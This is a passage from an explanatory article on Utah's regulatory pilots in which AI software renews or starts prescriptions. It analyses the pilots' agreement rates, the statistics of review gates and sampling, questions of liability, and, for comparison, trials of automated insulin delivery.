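| **Software escalated the case** | 28% of requests | 280 |
| Doctor agreed with the escalation | 69% of escalations | 193 |
| Doctor thought it overly cautious | 31% of escalations | 87 |

Neither article gives the number of cases. Fierce Healthcare describes the sample as small, and a 91% rate is much less certain if it comes from 100 cases than from 1,000.

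The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors. They may have been conscientious, but the company needs a high agreement rate to move to the next phase, and the pilot's terms don't require anyone to measure how many bad renewals the reviewers catch.

Fierce Healthcare reports that one doctor or the other found 97% of the renewals appropriate, which is the total of the first two groups of accepted renewals. A second doctor reviewed a case when the first had asked for more information, and the renewal counted as appropriate if either accepted it. This is the less useful of the two agreement rates because the second opinion could raise it but not lower it.

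On either figure, Doctronic would have missed Legion's 98% mark. The comparison is a little unfair, because Doctronic's drug list is much wider and a request for a recent laboratory result doesn't mean the renewal was wrong.

The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, draws a more favourable conclusion, reporting that doctors agreed with the software as often as they agreed with each other. The published percentages don't show that two doctors independently reviewed the same ordinary cases, which would make this finding reassuring. Doctors do seem to differ over how much information a renewal needs, since the second doctor overruled the first in about two-thirds of the disputed cases.

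The disagreements don't appear to have involved serious danger. About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy published an update, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Nobody had reported a serious safety incident, and Doctronic had rated the disagreements between "no risk" and "minor-to-moderate risk" on a published scale. The ratings cover only cases in which a doctor objected, so they exclude anything the software and the doctor both missed.

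An outside *red team*, a group that deliberately tries to make a system misbehave, found possible weaknesses. The office judged that the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely and that the software still couldn't dispense controlled drugs. It didn't yet have robust evidence that patients benefited, because the pilot leaves most measurements of benefit to later phases.

Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could respond to the overly cautious escalations by tuning the system to approve more cases. The state commented that "overcaution is appropriate and welcome" in a new system and that it was in no hurry to reduce it. The state's caution seems right for now, because a retuned version would approve some cases that the tested version sent to doctors, and the phase-one agreement rate provides no evidence about those cases.

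Under phase two, all 65 renewals that the first doctor questioned would have gone to the pharmacy before any doctor read them. Some patients would have started taking the drug before anybody asked for the missing test.

### Objections from doctors and a legal scholar

On April 20, 2026, before the results came out, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the state asking it to suspend the pilot immediately. Its members argued that every refill requires a fresh decision about the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works. They warned that without this decision, patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

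They also objected that nobody had consulted the board before the system went live. Their letter dates the agreement to January 6, 2026, but the state had signed it more than two months earlier. January 6 was the day of the public announcement, which Deseret News (2026) covered.

The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials noted that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed the letter and that the board's role is advisory. They said medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and suggested many changes, some of which the state adopted. Their main argument was that the pilot was already safe because a doctor reviewed every refill. Pavelle similarly told Axios in *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026) that the company was following the process as designed.

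That is a reasonable answer to a demand for immediate suspension, provided the doctors catch bad renewals. It doesn't answer the board's broader objection, because the purpose of the later phases is to stop requiring a doctor's decision before each refill.

The board's standard is also stricter than ordinary practice. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy points out in its May memorandum that a Utah pharmacist may give an emergency refill without the prescriber's authorisation, for 30 days or the quantity last dispensed. But the office admits that this isn't a complete defence of the pilot, partly because a pharmacist can talk to the patient in person.

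The office also recommended against requiring full medical records, partly on the grounds that Doctronic's formulary leaves out drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. This argument is weaker, because the signed list includes metformin, a diabetes drug for which the same memorandum describes kidney tests as relevant. The list also includes apixaban and rivaroxaban, and the office later proposed requiring current laboratory results before any renewal of either drug. The formulary excludes some riskier treatments, such as injections, but this doesn't remove the need for test results.

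In June, the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internal medicine doctors and medical students, urged the board to oppose any move to autonomous renewals without independently validated evidence. It argued that agreement rates alone don't show the software is safe. An evaluation should also look for important problems the software misses, refills it wrongly approves or denies, and worse results for disadvantaged groups.

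Much of that evidence could come from phase one. Independent doctors could take a random sample of renewals, obtain each patient's full record and look for anything that both the software and Doctronic's reviewers had missed. This wouldn't require giving any patient an unreviewed prescription, so the demand isn't simply a way to block autonomy forever. Doctors have a professional interest in keeping the authority to prescribe, but the criticism of agreement rates is still sound.

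Michelle Mello, a professor of health law at Stanford, raised different problems in a March 2026 article. According to Stanford Law School's summary, Mello thought the pilot had meaningful safeguards but was concerned that the state planned no independent evaluation after launch. Mello also warned that patients could lose a useful prompt to see a doctor, since many doctors use expiring prescriptions to bring people in for preventive care. If a refill takes only minutes, an unrelated illness may go unnoticed, and an agreement rate for renewals wouldn't measure that.

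According to TechTarget, Mello is also concerned that once an organisation has accepted an AI system, the vendor may change it substantially without facing the same scrutiny again. Mello is now listed as a member of Utah's healthcare AI advisory group.

### Changes to Doctronic's pilot

The state has since made it harder for Doctronic to advance. According to the FAQ, Doctronic could originally move to phase two after 250 prescriptions in total. Now each group of medications needs its own 250 prescriptions before it can advance, and the office still has to approve the move.

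The new rule fixes a weakness in the old one, under which 250 renewals, mostly for allergy tablets and cholesterol drugs, could have ended pre-action review for anticoagulants too. Something similar may still be possible within a group, depending on how the office defines the groups. The formulary's classes would be rather broad for this purpose. Its class for drugs that affect clotting includes both aspirin and apixaban, so aspirin renewals could count towards sending apixaban without prior review.

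The count is of patients in the signed agreement but of prescriptions in the FAQ. Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that many patients come back almost immediately for a second or third renewal, so 250 prescriptions could come from far fewer than 250 people. Three renewals for one person provide less evidence than renewals for three people, because they involve the same kidneys and the same medical history.

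The office has also removed two drugs from the formulary: flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms, and butalbital, a sedative in some headache medicines. For steroids such as prednisone, the May memorandum proposed that the software never renew a short course with a tapering dose. Patients on long-term prednisone would need to see a doctor at day 60 and every three months after that for checks of their blood sugar, bone density and adrenal glands. The FAQ's list of changes to the contract includes the removal of the two drugs and the new promotion rule, but not the steroid limits.

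Outside validation addresses part of Mello's criticism. The state's slides list a third-party check of Doctronic's reported data and an independent evaluation that had already begun. The data check could show whether the company calculated its agreement rate correctly, but the evaluators would have to review the cases to find out whether the approved renewals were good decisions.

Relations with the medical board have improved too. The board now has an AI working group that meets regularly with the office and reviews proposals before approval. The slides include a request for the board to help evaluate about 40 new proposals.

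### Who signs and who is liable

According to the FAQ, the doctor named on each renewal is the prescriber of record and is accountable for the order, even in the phases where no doctor reads it before it goes out.

The signed agreement gives that doctor considerable protection from discipline. Utah's Division of Professional Licensing agreed not to enforce its rules on unlawful and unprofessional conduct against doctors merely for being the named prescriber, as long as they relied on the software and had no direct contact with the patient. This clause is hard to reconcile with the FAQ, which describes the licensing standards for responsible clinicians as unchanged.

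The protection makes sense because few doctors would put their name on thousands of renewals if they could lose their licence over any one of them. But it makes the threat of lawsuits a much more important incentive to be careful.

The agreement preserves patients' right to sue, but according to the May memorandum, Doctronic tried to restrict that right in its terms of service. It disclaimed liability for medical malpractice, denied that its services created a doctor–patient relationship, and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office proposed deleting the malpractice waiver and removing the other two limits for renewals under the pilot. It reasoned that Doctronic was in effect exercising the kind of clinical judgement that exposes a doctor to malpractice claims.

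The FAQ now describes a general ban on company terms that broadly disclaim liability for medical harm. Each company must also carry malpractice insurance that covers AI, or insure itself. Doctronic has such a policy and calls it the first of its kind, according to Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026).

Insurance doesn't settle who would be liable in court. Normally the doctor who signs a prescription is responsible for it. Mello told Marketplace it was unclear whether the company behind the AI would be too, mostly because nobody had yet asked the courts to decide. A patient harmed by a phase-two renewal might sue the named doctor, who never saw the case, or the company, which holds no medical licence.

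### First prescriptions and newer pilots

In October 2026 Utah approved the first pilot in which AI starts a treatment instead of continuing one. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that Nolla Health's service treats acne and costs from $4.99 a month. The software is already prescribing for some patients, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*.

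Starting a drug is riskier than renewing it, because the patient hasn't shown they can tolerate it and the software has to make the diagnosis. The state compensated by choosing a mild condition and low-risk drugs. Nolla's software may prescribe only treatments that patients put on their skin, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. It may not prescribe pills, hormones or isotretinoin, a powerful acne drug that can cause severe birth defects. Rules block or escalate requests from anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who has severe acne.

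Nolla's first stage is stricter than Doctronic's in one important way, because two independent doctors must both approve each prescription, whereas Doctronic's 97% counted approval by either of two. Nolla's required agreement rate of 95% is lower than Legion's, but the rule against missed exclusions partly makes up for that. A single agreement rate would give doctors' reasonable disagreement about which cream to try first the same weight as a prescription for somebody who should never have received one.

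A record of no missed exclusions is weak evidence if few patients have tested the exclusions. If three pregnant women apply during the first stage and the software blocks all three, that doesn't reliably show it will block the next hundred.

Nolla must report any severe adverse event or critical system failure within 24 hours. After either, doctors immediately go back to reviewing every prescription. According to the FAQ, independent auditors and academic health organisations will examine the decision logs and test the software's limits.

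The office's FAQ also covers two other companies, August AI and Expect Fitness. August AI has a renewal pilot on the same general model as Doctronic's and Legion's. Expect Fitness has a platform that assesses patients, screens their symptoms and gives them conservative physical therapy exercises, but it doesn't prescribe drugs.

Nolla's 12-month term begins only when its service is available to customers and the company has notified the state, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026). Doctronic's term began at signing, so part of it passed before the public announcement.

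Doctronic's first term ended in October 2026. The agreement allows the company to request one extension of up to 12 months, while the FAQ mentions up to two extensions. No extension is automatic, and the FAQ doesn't record one, or a move to phase two. Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in phase one about seven months after it began. Without an extension, the state's ordinary rules apply again and Doctronic's software can no longer authorise renewals.

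## How many reviewed cases justify less review

Utah's refill pilots end pre-action review after 250 cases, if the results are good enough and the state agrees, and move to sampled review after another 1,000. Reviewing 250 cases would probably reveal whether a system often gets renewals wrong. But 250 cases are too few to rule out a serious error that occurs once every few hundred renewals, and a company renewing thousands of prescriptions would make that error regularly.

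### A clean record

Suppose doctors check 250 renewals and find no serious error. The true error rate may still be above zero, because a rare error may not have come up yet. Call the rate p. The chance that one renewal has no serious error is 1 − p, and the chance that n renewals in a row have none is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians usually look for the rate at which such a lucky run would happen only 5% of the time:

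(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If doctors review 250 renewals and find no errors, the upper limit on the true error rate is 1.19% at 95% confidence. At any higher rate, they would have had less than a 5% chance of finding no errors.

Dividing 3 by n, a shortcut called the *rule of three*, gives nearly the same answer (3 ÷ 250 = 1.2%). It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small, so the first equation becomes np ≈ 3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended the rule for more than 30 cases in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), when surgeons were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths. They took it from a 1983 paper by Hanley, cited there as "If nothing goes wrong is everything alright?" Aronson, in *When I use a word . . . Medical powers of three*, applies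 it to drug trials: a side effect that nobody sees among 1,000 people may still affect up to 0.3% of later patients.

| Renewals in a row with no serious error | Upper limit on the error rate | Serious errors in the next 10,000 renewals at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 250 (Utah's first phase) | 1.19% | 119 |
| 1,250 (both phases) | 0.24% | 24 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

If the true rate were 1.19%, the 1,000 renewals in phase two would contain about 12 serious errors, all of which would go to the pharmacy before a doctor read them. One serious error among the first 250 would raise the limit to about 1.9%.

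The calculation assumes that doctors recognise every serious error. If they recognise only half, 250 reviewed renewals count as about 125, and the limit doubles to 2.4%. Repeat patients can have the same effect. If the 250 renewals came from 125 patients with two each, and the software always got both right or both wrong, they would also count as only 125 independent cases. A new version of the software would need a new count.

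The upper limit is a worst case, and the true rate is usually lower. In simulations on the blog Decision Science News that stopped counting halfway to the first defect, almost all the limits were above the true rate. Comparing the limit with an ordinary estimate can therefore mislead people. If doctors were known to make a serious error in 0.5% of renewals, the software's upper limit of 1.2% would make it look more than twice as bad, even though nobody had seen it make such an error.

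*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that cautious 95% limits may backfire when people use them in later predictions or decisions. It recommends a Bayesian approach, which combines new results with what people already know. For example, if a silent trial of the same software had found two serious errors in 1,000 renewals, adding the 250 live renewals with no serious errors would give 2 in 1,250, or 0.16%, with an upper limit of about 0.5%. Combining them is valid only if the silent cases resemble the live ones.

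Without earlier evidence, a Bayesian estimate of the error rate depends heavily on the starting assumption, or *prior*. After 250 clean renewals, a uniform prior, which treats every error rate as equally likely beforehand, gives an average of 0.4%. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice meant to be neutral, gives 0.2%. Because the choice of prior alone can double the estimate, a regulator is probably better off asking for more cases than arguing about priors.

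### The chance of passing an agreement gate

The terms that the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy set for Legion Health don't require a clean record. They require more than 98% agreement in the first 250 requests, which allows at most four disagreements. If d is the true disagreement rate, the chance of passing is the sum of the chances of getting 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 disagreements:

chance of passing = Σ C(250, k) × d^k × (1 − d)^(250 − k), for k = 0 to 4

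C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the 250 renewals the doctors disagree with. The same method works for Legion's second gate, which requires more than 99% agreement in the next 1,000 requests.

| True agreement rate | Passes the first gate (at most 4 disagreements in 250) | Passes the second gate (at most 9 in 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 96% | 3% | Almost never |
| 97% | 13% | Almost never |
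| 98% | 44% | 0.5% |
| 99% | 89% | 46% |
| 99.5% | 99% | 97% |

The first gate separates good systems from bad ones only roughly. A system with a true rate of 97%, which falls short of the standard, gets through about one time in eight, and one with 99% fails about one time in nine. (A system whose true rate was 91%, the figure from Doctronic's first reviewers, would have about one chance in a million.)

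The second gate is much harder to pass by luck because it uses four times as many cases. But review in that phase happens after the prescription has gone out, so a system with 97% agreement would send about 30 questionable renewals to pharmacies before failing. A system with a true agreement rate of 99% will also fail the second gate more often than not, so a company needs a rate comfortably above 99% to expect to pass.

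Allowing retries weakens any gate. If a company that missed a benchmark could start a new count of 250, a 97% system would have about an even chance of passing within five attempts. Requiring a clean run has the same problem if the count restarts after every error. A system that makes a serious error in 1.2% of renewals would take about 1,600 renewals on average to produce 250 clean ones in a row, and would make around 20 serious errors in the process. A failed attempt should therefore count against the next one unless the company has changed the software and can explain what it fixed.

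### Agreement and correctness

All of this treats a disagreement as a mistake by the software. But the agreement rate depends on the share of renewals that are wrong (e), the share of wrong renewals that reviewers object to (c), and the share of sound renewals that they object to (f).

agreement rate = 1 − [e × c + (1 − e) × f]

Here are two invented systems with different reviewers:

| | System A, strict reviewers | System B, lenient reviewers |
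|---|---|---|
| Wrong renewals (e) | 0.5% | 3% |
| Share of wrong renewals reviewers object to (c) | 80% | 20% |
| Share of sound renewals reviewers object to (f) | 2.5% | 0.2% |
| Agreement rate | 97.1% | 99.2% |
| Chance of passing Legion's first gate | 15% | 95% |
| Wrong renewals that get past reviewers, as a share of all renewals | 0.1% | 2.4% |

System B makes six times as many errors, yet it is far more likely to pass. Even a perfect system would have only about a 1 in 200 chance of passing if its reviewers objected to 5% of sound renewals. A company can therefore improve its chances by hiring reviewers who object less often, as well as by improving its software.

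When a doctor disagrees with Doctronic's software, it is hard to tell whether the software made a mistake. TechTarget gives the example of a doctor who asked for laboratory results. The software may have overlooked something important, or that doctor may prefer to see a recent test when another doctor wouldn't need one.

In the urgent-care study in Doctronic's proposal to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, experts reviewed the cases where the software's diagnosis differed from the clinician's and preferred the software's in 36.1% of them. The exact figure may be off because it comes from the company's own study, but some of the disagreements are surely the clinician's mistake.

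The agreement rate also depends on which cases are counted. Doctronic's 91% and 97% cover only the renewals its software recommended. Including the escalations that Fierce Healthcare reports lowers the first doctors' agreement with the software to 85% (0.72 × 91% + 0.28 × 69%).

Including escalations in the agreement rate penalises software for overcaution, which Utah says it welcomes, but leaving them out lets a company raise its rate by escalating all but the easiest cases. Doctronic has to report separate agreement rates for the requests its software accepts and those it denies, which is better than one combined figure. The rules for a gate should specify in advance which rate applies.

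### Second opinions and blinded double review

Doctronic's 97% figure includes second opinions, but only disputed renewals received one, so the second opinions could not have lowered the figure. Even a second doctor who decided by coin toss would, on average, have raised it from 91% to 95.5%.

To see what the missing second opinions might have changed, suppose the second doctor had read every recommended renewal and been as strict as the first, objecting to 9% overall. The top row below follows from that assumption, and the bottom row comes from the published results.

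| Per 100 recommended renewals | Second doctor accepts | Second doctor objects |
|---|---|---|
| First doctor accepts | 85 | 6 |
| First doctor objects | 6 | 3 |

Both doctors would accept only 85 of the 100. They would agree with each other in 88 cases (85 + 3), slightly fewer than the 91 in which each agreed with the software. These figures would fit the State of Utah's statement that reviewers agree with the software as often as with each other, but the slides give no rates, so we can't tell whether the real figures are similar.

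Agreement of 88% also sounds better than it is. Two doctors who each objected to a random 9% of cases would agree 83.6% of the time by chance (0.91² + 0.09²). *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this by measuring how much of the possible improvement over chance the doctors achieve:

kappa = (0.88 − 0.836) ÷ (1 − 0.836) ≈ 0.27

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. At 0.27, the two doctors would mostly object to different renewals, so treating either doctor's objections as a list of the software's errors would make little sense.

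A fairer test is *blinded double review*. Two doctors decide the same random sample of requests, which includes some the software approved and some it escalated. Each doctor has the patient's full record but can't see the software's decision or the other doctor's. A third doctor, who doesn't know which decision came from the software, then judges every case where the three decisions differ and some where they all match.

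The main result would be the difference between how often the software agrees with a doctor and how often the doctors agree with each other. If doctors agree with each other 90% of the time, software that agrees with them 90% of the time is doing about as well as a colleague would, and it would be unreasonable to require 98% agreement before reducing review. The third doctor's judgements then show whether the software or the doctors make worse mistakes.

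Showing that the software is no more than three percentage points worse than a doctor takes more than 250 cases. If the two comparisons give different answers in 12% of cases and the software is really as good as a doctor, a study would need about 800 cases for an 80% chance of showing this. Reviewing that many takes a lot of doctors' time, but the cases can come from phase one, when a doctor reviews every renewal anyway.

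### Severity and drug groups

Scoring disagreements by severity is one way to stop quibbles from counting as much as dangerous renewals. For example, a difference of preference could score 0 points, a minor risk 1, a moderate risk 10 and a serious risk 100. A system with eight disagreements in 250 cases, six of them matters of preference and two minor, would fail Legion's gate but score 2 points. A system with two minor disagreements and one serious one would pass the gate but score 102.

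Doctronic already rates the risk of its disagreements, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, so a score like this wouldn't need much extra work. The weights are somewhat arbitrary, and someone other than the company should assign the ratings. In a total score, a good record on minor errors can also offset a serious one, so it makes sense to set a separate limit on serious errors.

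Nolla Health's gate does roughly this by requiring a 95% agreement rate and no missed exclusions. The second condition proves little when few patients test it, because n in the clean-record formula counts only the patients the software should have blocked. After three correct blocks out of three, the true failure rate could still be as high as 63% (1 − 0.05^(1/3)). Nolla could test the exclusions much faster with a few thousand simulated patients.

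The same arithmetic supports counting cases separately for each drug group. Under Doctronic's original rule, 250 renewals in total could have included only 25 for anticoagulants. Even if those 25 had no serious errors, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 11%. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's new rule of 250 per group lowers that limit to 1.2% for each group with no serious errors.

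Doctronic's formulary sorts its drugs into nine classes. If the state used these classes as the groups, doctors would review at least 2,250 renewals before the whole formulary could advance, and the less common classes would take much longer. This delay seems acceptable because the common classes could advance first.

Having more groups also makes it more likely that a bad one will show a clean record by chance. If the software made serious errors in 1.2% of renewals in each of nine groups, there would be a 37% chance that at least one group had a clean record after 250 renewals (1 − 0.95^9). *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several rule-of-three limits causes the opposite problem by compounding their pessimism. Averaging the limits of nine clean groups gives an overall limit of 1.2%, but pooling their 2,250 clean renewals gives 0.13%. The state should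 use a group's own limit to decide whether to promote that group, and the pooled limit to estimate how much harm the whole pilot might do.

### How long sampling takes to find an error

In phase three, Doctronic's doctors will review 5 to 10% of renewals each month. Suppose they review a random 10%, and the software makes a particular error once in every 1,000 renewals. Each renewal then has a 1 in 10,000 chance of both containing the error and being reviewed. By the rule of three, it takes about 30,000 renewals for the doctors to have a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once. By then, about 30 patients will have received a wrong renewal, about 27 of them without a doctor's review.

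| Share of renewals reviewed | Renewals needed if reviewers always recognise the error | If they recognise it half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3,000 | 6,000 |
| 10% | 30,000 | 60,000 |
| 5% | 60,000 | 120,000 |

A service with 1,000 renewals a month would need two and a half years to reach 30,000. It might see the error sooner, since there is an even chance of seeing it within about 6,900 renewals. But reviewers may dismiss a single case as a one-off, and a 95% chance of seeing two cases requires about 47,000 renewals.

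Doctors can make better use of the same review time by checking a larger share of the riskier renewals. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 monthly renewals are for anticoagulants. Reviewing all 50, plus 50 of the other 950, takes no more time than reviewing a random 100. For an error that occurs once in 1,000 anticoagulant renewals, this cuts the time needed from 50 years to five. That is still far too long, which suggests that sampled review is the wrong level of supervision for a drug with few users and dangerous errors, unless the errors would be discovered some other way.

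Doctronic's proposal also includes an automated check of every patient interaction by a language model. If the model recognised only 30% of these errors, it would have a 95% chance of flagging one within about 10,000 renewals, a third of the number needed by doctors reading a perfect 10% sample. But the checking model could share the first model's weaknesses and miss all of these errors. Utah's terms for Nolla also require review of every reported adverse event or clinical disagreement, which helps with errors that patients or pharmacists notice.

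### Stopping early

Requiring a fixed number of reviews can waste time. If doctors object to five of the first 30 renewals, the system has already failed Legion's gate, and reviewing the other 220 before acting on that failure would be pointless.

Promoting a system as soon as it passes a check is riskier than waiting until the end, because each check gives a mediocre system another chance to pass by luck. Suppose officials checked Legion's results after every 50 requests and promoted the software the first time its agreement rate was above 98%. A system with a true rate of 97% would then pass 36% of the time, compared with 13% if they checked only once, at the end.

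A *sequential test* accounts for repeated checks of the results by requiring stronger evidence before stopping. In the best-known version, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, the team chooses an agreement rate that is good enough and one that isn't, say 99% and 97%. It then tracks the ratio of the results' likelihood at 97% to their likelihood at 99%. The ratio starts at 1. Each disagreement multiplies it by 3 (3% ÷ 1%), and each agreement by about 0.98 (97% ÷ 99%). The system fails if the ratio reaches 19 and passes if it falls to 1/19, which keeps the chances of failing a 99% system and of passing a 97% system at about 5% each.

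With these settings, a system with no disagreements passes after 145 renewals, and each disagreement adds about 55 more. A third disagreement within the first 20 renewals means failure. On average, the test takes about 290 renewals for a system with 99% agreement and 200 for one with 97%, while a fixed test with the same error rates would need a little over 500. Some runs will take much longer than average, so the team should set a maximum number of renewals.

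This test only measures agreement, and even after 145 renewals without a serious error, the serious error rate could still be as high as 2%. Utah could use a sequential test to fail systems early, but still require the full number of reviewed renewals in every drug group before promoting a system.

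## Automated insulin delivery, where approval of each dose was removed in steps

Insulin pumps now do much more without approval than prescribing software does, and their developers mostly tested each step by measuring what happened to patients. A pump sold outside the United States from 2009 could stop insulin for up to two hours without the user's consent. By 2022, researchers had tested a pump that chose every dose and did not let the user change any of them. They are now trying to remove the user's last regular task, telling the pump about meals.

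### The control loop

People with type 1 diabetes make no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they have to take it for life. Too little damages the eyes and kidneys over years, and a serious shortage can cause *ketoacidosis*, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Too much can cause confusion, seizures or a coma within hours. A *severe low* is low blood glucose for which someone needs another person's help, though the definition varies between trials.

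An automated system has a sensor under the skin that reads glucose about every five minutes, an algorithm that calculates how much insulin to give, and a pump that delivers it through a thin tube. The next readings show the effect, and the algorithm adjusts the next dose.

The pump supplies a trickle of *background insulin* all day. Larger doses cover meals, and *correction doses* bring down glucose that is already too high. Users of ordinary pumps calculate a mealtime dose roughly like this:

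dose = (carbohydrate ÷ carbohydrate ratio) + ((glucose − target) ÷ sensitivity) − insulin still active

Suppose a man is about to eat 60 g of carbohydrate and needs one unit of insulin for every 10 g. His glucose is 190 mg/dL (milligrams per decilitre), his target is 110, each unit lowers his glucose by 40, and one unit from an earlier dose is still active. He needs 6 + 2 − 1 = 7 units. If he takes them and the meal contains only 30 g, he has taken three units too many. By the same arithmetic, the extra insulin would lower his glucose by another 120 mg/dL, which could put him in serious danger unless he ate something.

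Delays make automated dosing harder. Insulin delivered under the skin takes effect slowly and keeps working for hours, and the sensor's readings lag slightly behind blood glucose. The pump can't remove insulin it has already delivered, so the algorithm has to base each dose on predicted glucose levels.

| Step | What the device does without approval | What the user still does |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold suspension | Stops background insulin when glucose is low | Sets the background rate, gives all other doses |
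| Predictive suspension | Stops background insulin when it forecasts a low | The same |
| Hybrid closed loop | Raises and lowers background insulin | Gives meal and correction doses |
| Hybrid loop with corrections | Also gives correction doses | Counts carbohydrate and gives meal doses |
| Rough meal announcements | Chooses every dose | Reports a meal as usual, larger or smaller |
| Full closed loop | Also handles meals nobody has announced | Changes the tubing and sensor, responds to alarms |

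### Stopping insulin

It was sensible to automate stopping insulin first. If the pump stops insulin by mistake, glucose rises, but high glucose usually causes harm more slowly than low glucose and is easier to correct. The stop also ended automatically after two hours.

*Threshold-Based Insulin-Pump Interruption for Reduction of Hypoglycemia* (Bergenstal, Klonoff and colleagues, 2013) reports the ASPIRE In-Home trial, which randomised 247 people who often had low glucose at night to a pump with or without automatic suspension of insulin, usually set to act at 70 mg/dL. Over three months, people with the feature had 31.8% fewer night-time lows, and a measure combining the depth and length of those lows was 37.5% lower. HbA1c, a blood test used to estimate average glucose, was about the same in both groups, so the pauses hadn't simply replaced low glucose with high glucose.

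All four severe lows occurred in the group without the feature. If the feature made no difference, all four would occur in that group by chance about one time in 15, so the severe events alone are weak evidence that it prevents them. In one of the four, the sensor never read below 76, so a pump set to stop at 70 would have kept delivering insulin.

The trial also shows how slowly glucose responds to changes in insulin. Glucose was still below 70 after 33.1% of the 1,438 night-time suspensions that lasted the full two hours. Two hours after insulin resumed, it was above 200 in 26%, although some people may have eaten in the meantime. Medtronic, which made the pump, sponsored the trial and took part in the analysis. When the results came out, the feature had been on sale elsewhere for four years, but the FDA was still reviewing it.

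A pump that waits until glucose reaches 70 mg/dL acts late, so the next pumps used a forecast. *Severe Hypoglycemia*, a review of the problem in children and adolescents, explains that Medtronic's MiniMed 640G stops background insulin if glucose is within 70 mg/dL of the user's low limit and the algorithm predicts it will be only 20 mg/dL above that limit in 30 minutes. *Lost in Translation* reports that a 103-person trial of Basal-IQ, a similar system from Tandem Diabetes Care, found fewer lows and no rebound to high glucose. *Utility and precision evidence of technology* covers 11 studies of the two kinds of suspension, ten of them randomised, with 1,130 participants in total.

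A forecast can be wrong even when the sensor reading is accurate. But a false alarm made the user miss at most a couple of hours of background insulin, the same limit as before. The pump could therefore act on its own in more situations without being able to do much more harm.

### Adding insulin

Letting a pump add insulin was a bigger change, because its mistakes could now cause low blood sugar, which it was supposed to prevent. The MiniMed 670G could raise and lower background insulin, but users still gave their own meal and correction doses. *Pivotal trial of a hybrid closed-loop system in type 1 diabetes (T1D)* describes how 124 people aged 14 or over used it for three months, mostly at home but with five supervised nights in a hotel.

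Nobody had severe low blood glucose or ketoacidosis. medwireNews' *Hyperglycaemia most frequent issue with artificial pancreas use* (2016) reports 28 device-related events, most of them high glucose and all mild enough to resolve at home. The FDA approved the system for adults and adolescents in 2016 and lowered the minimum age to 7 in 2018, according to NEJM Journal Watch.

That was weak evidence for approval in some ways. The trial had no control group, and the researchers acknowledged, in a passage reproduced by Diabetes Research Connection, that the participants were relatively healthy and already had well-controlled diabetes. Still, a clean record is stronger evidence here than it is for prescription renewals, because severe lows are common without automation. The trial covered about 31 person-years, so the rule of three gives an upper limit of roughly 10 severe lows per 100 person-years.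 *Multicenter, Randomized Trial of a Bionic Pancreas in Type 1 Diabetes* (Russell, Beck and Damiano, 2022) cites a US registry with a rate of 24.1 per 100 person-years. Healthier participants would probably have had fewer anyway, but the trial was large enough to rule out a device that made severe lows much more common than usual.

Tandem's Control-IQ added automatic correction doses. Brown, Kovatchev and Beck (2019) randomised 168 people to Control-IQ or to a pump and sensor without automatic dosing. The main outcome was *time in range*, the share of the day with glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL. Over six months it rose from 61% to 71% with Control-IQ and stayed at 59% without it. After adjustment, the difference was 11 percentage points, or about 2.6 hours a day.

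People using Control-IQ also spent 13 fewer minutes a day below 70 mg/dL, even though the pump could now give extra insulin on its own. The difference in time in range was largest at 5 a.m. (89% with Control-IQ, 62% without), when most users are asleep and can't approve doses. Neither group had any severe lows, and one person in the Control-IQ group had ketoacidosis.

The improvement seems to last outside trials. *One Year Real-World Use of the Control-IQ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop Technology* covers more than 9,000 users, whose time in range rose by over 10 percentage points and remained at that level for a year. The analysis included only people with 12 consecutive months of use, so it excludes anyone who stopped using the system sooner.

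### Rough meal announcements

The iLet, from Beta Bionics, removes the user's approval entirely. The user enters their body weight to start, and the device calculates everything else and adapts as it collects readings. At meals, the user chooses breakfast, lunch or dinner and reports whether the amount of carbohydrate is usual, larger than usual or smaller than usual. The device immediately gives about 75% of the insulin it estimates for that meal.

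Russell and colleagues randomised 219 people to the iLet and 107 to their usual treatment with a glucose sensor. Both groups began with glucose in range 51% of the time on average. After 13 weeks, this had risen to 65% with the iLet and 54% without it, an adjusted difference of 11 percentage points. The gain matches that in the Control-IQ trial, although 30% of the comparison group in the iLet trial were already using a hybrid closed loop. Giving up carbohydrate counting and control over doses therefore did no visible harm on average. The benefit was smaller for people whose glucose was already well controlled, so someone who doses expertly may gain little from handing control to the device.

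The results on severe low blood sugar are less reassuring, with ten episodes on the iLet and three on usual treatment, or 17.7 and 10.8 per 100 person-years. The difference could easily be due to chance, but with so few episodes, the true rate with the iLet could be anywhere from less than half the usual rate to about nine times as high.

The researchers therefore relied more on the time people spent below 54 mg/dL, which hardly differed between the groups. The trial could measure this quite precisely because, at one reading every five minutes, the iLet group would have produced about five million readings in 13 weeks. Time below 54 mg/dL is a good warning sign, but it doesn't measure how often someone needed rescuing.

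### Meals without notice

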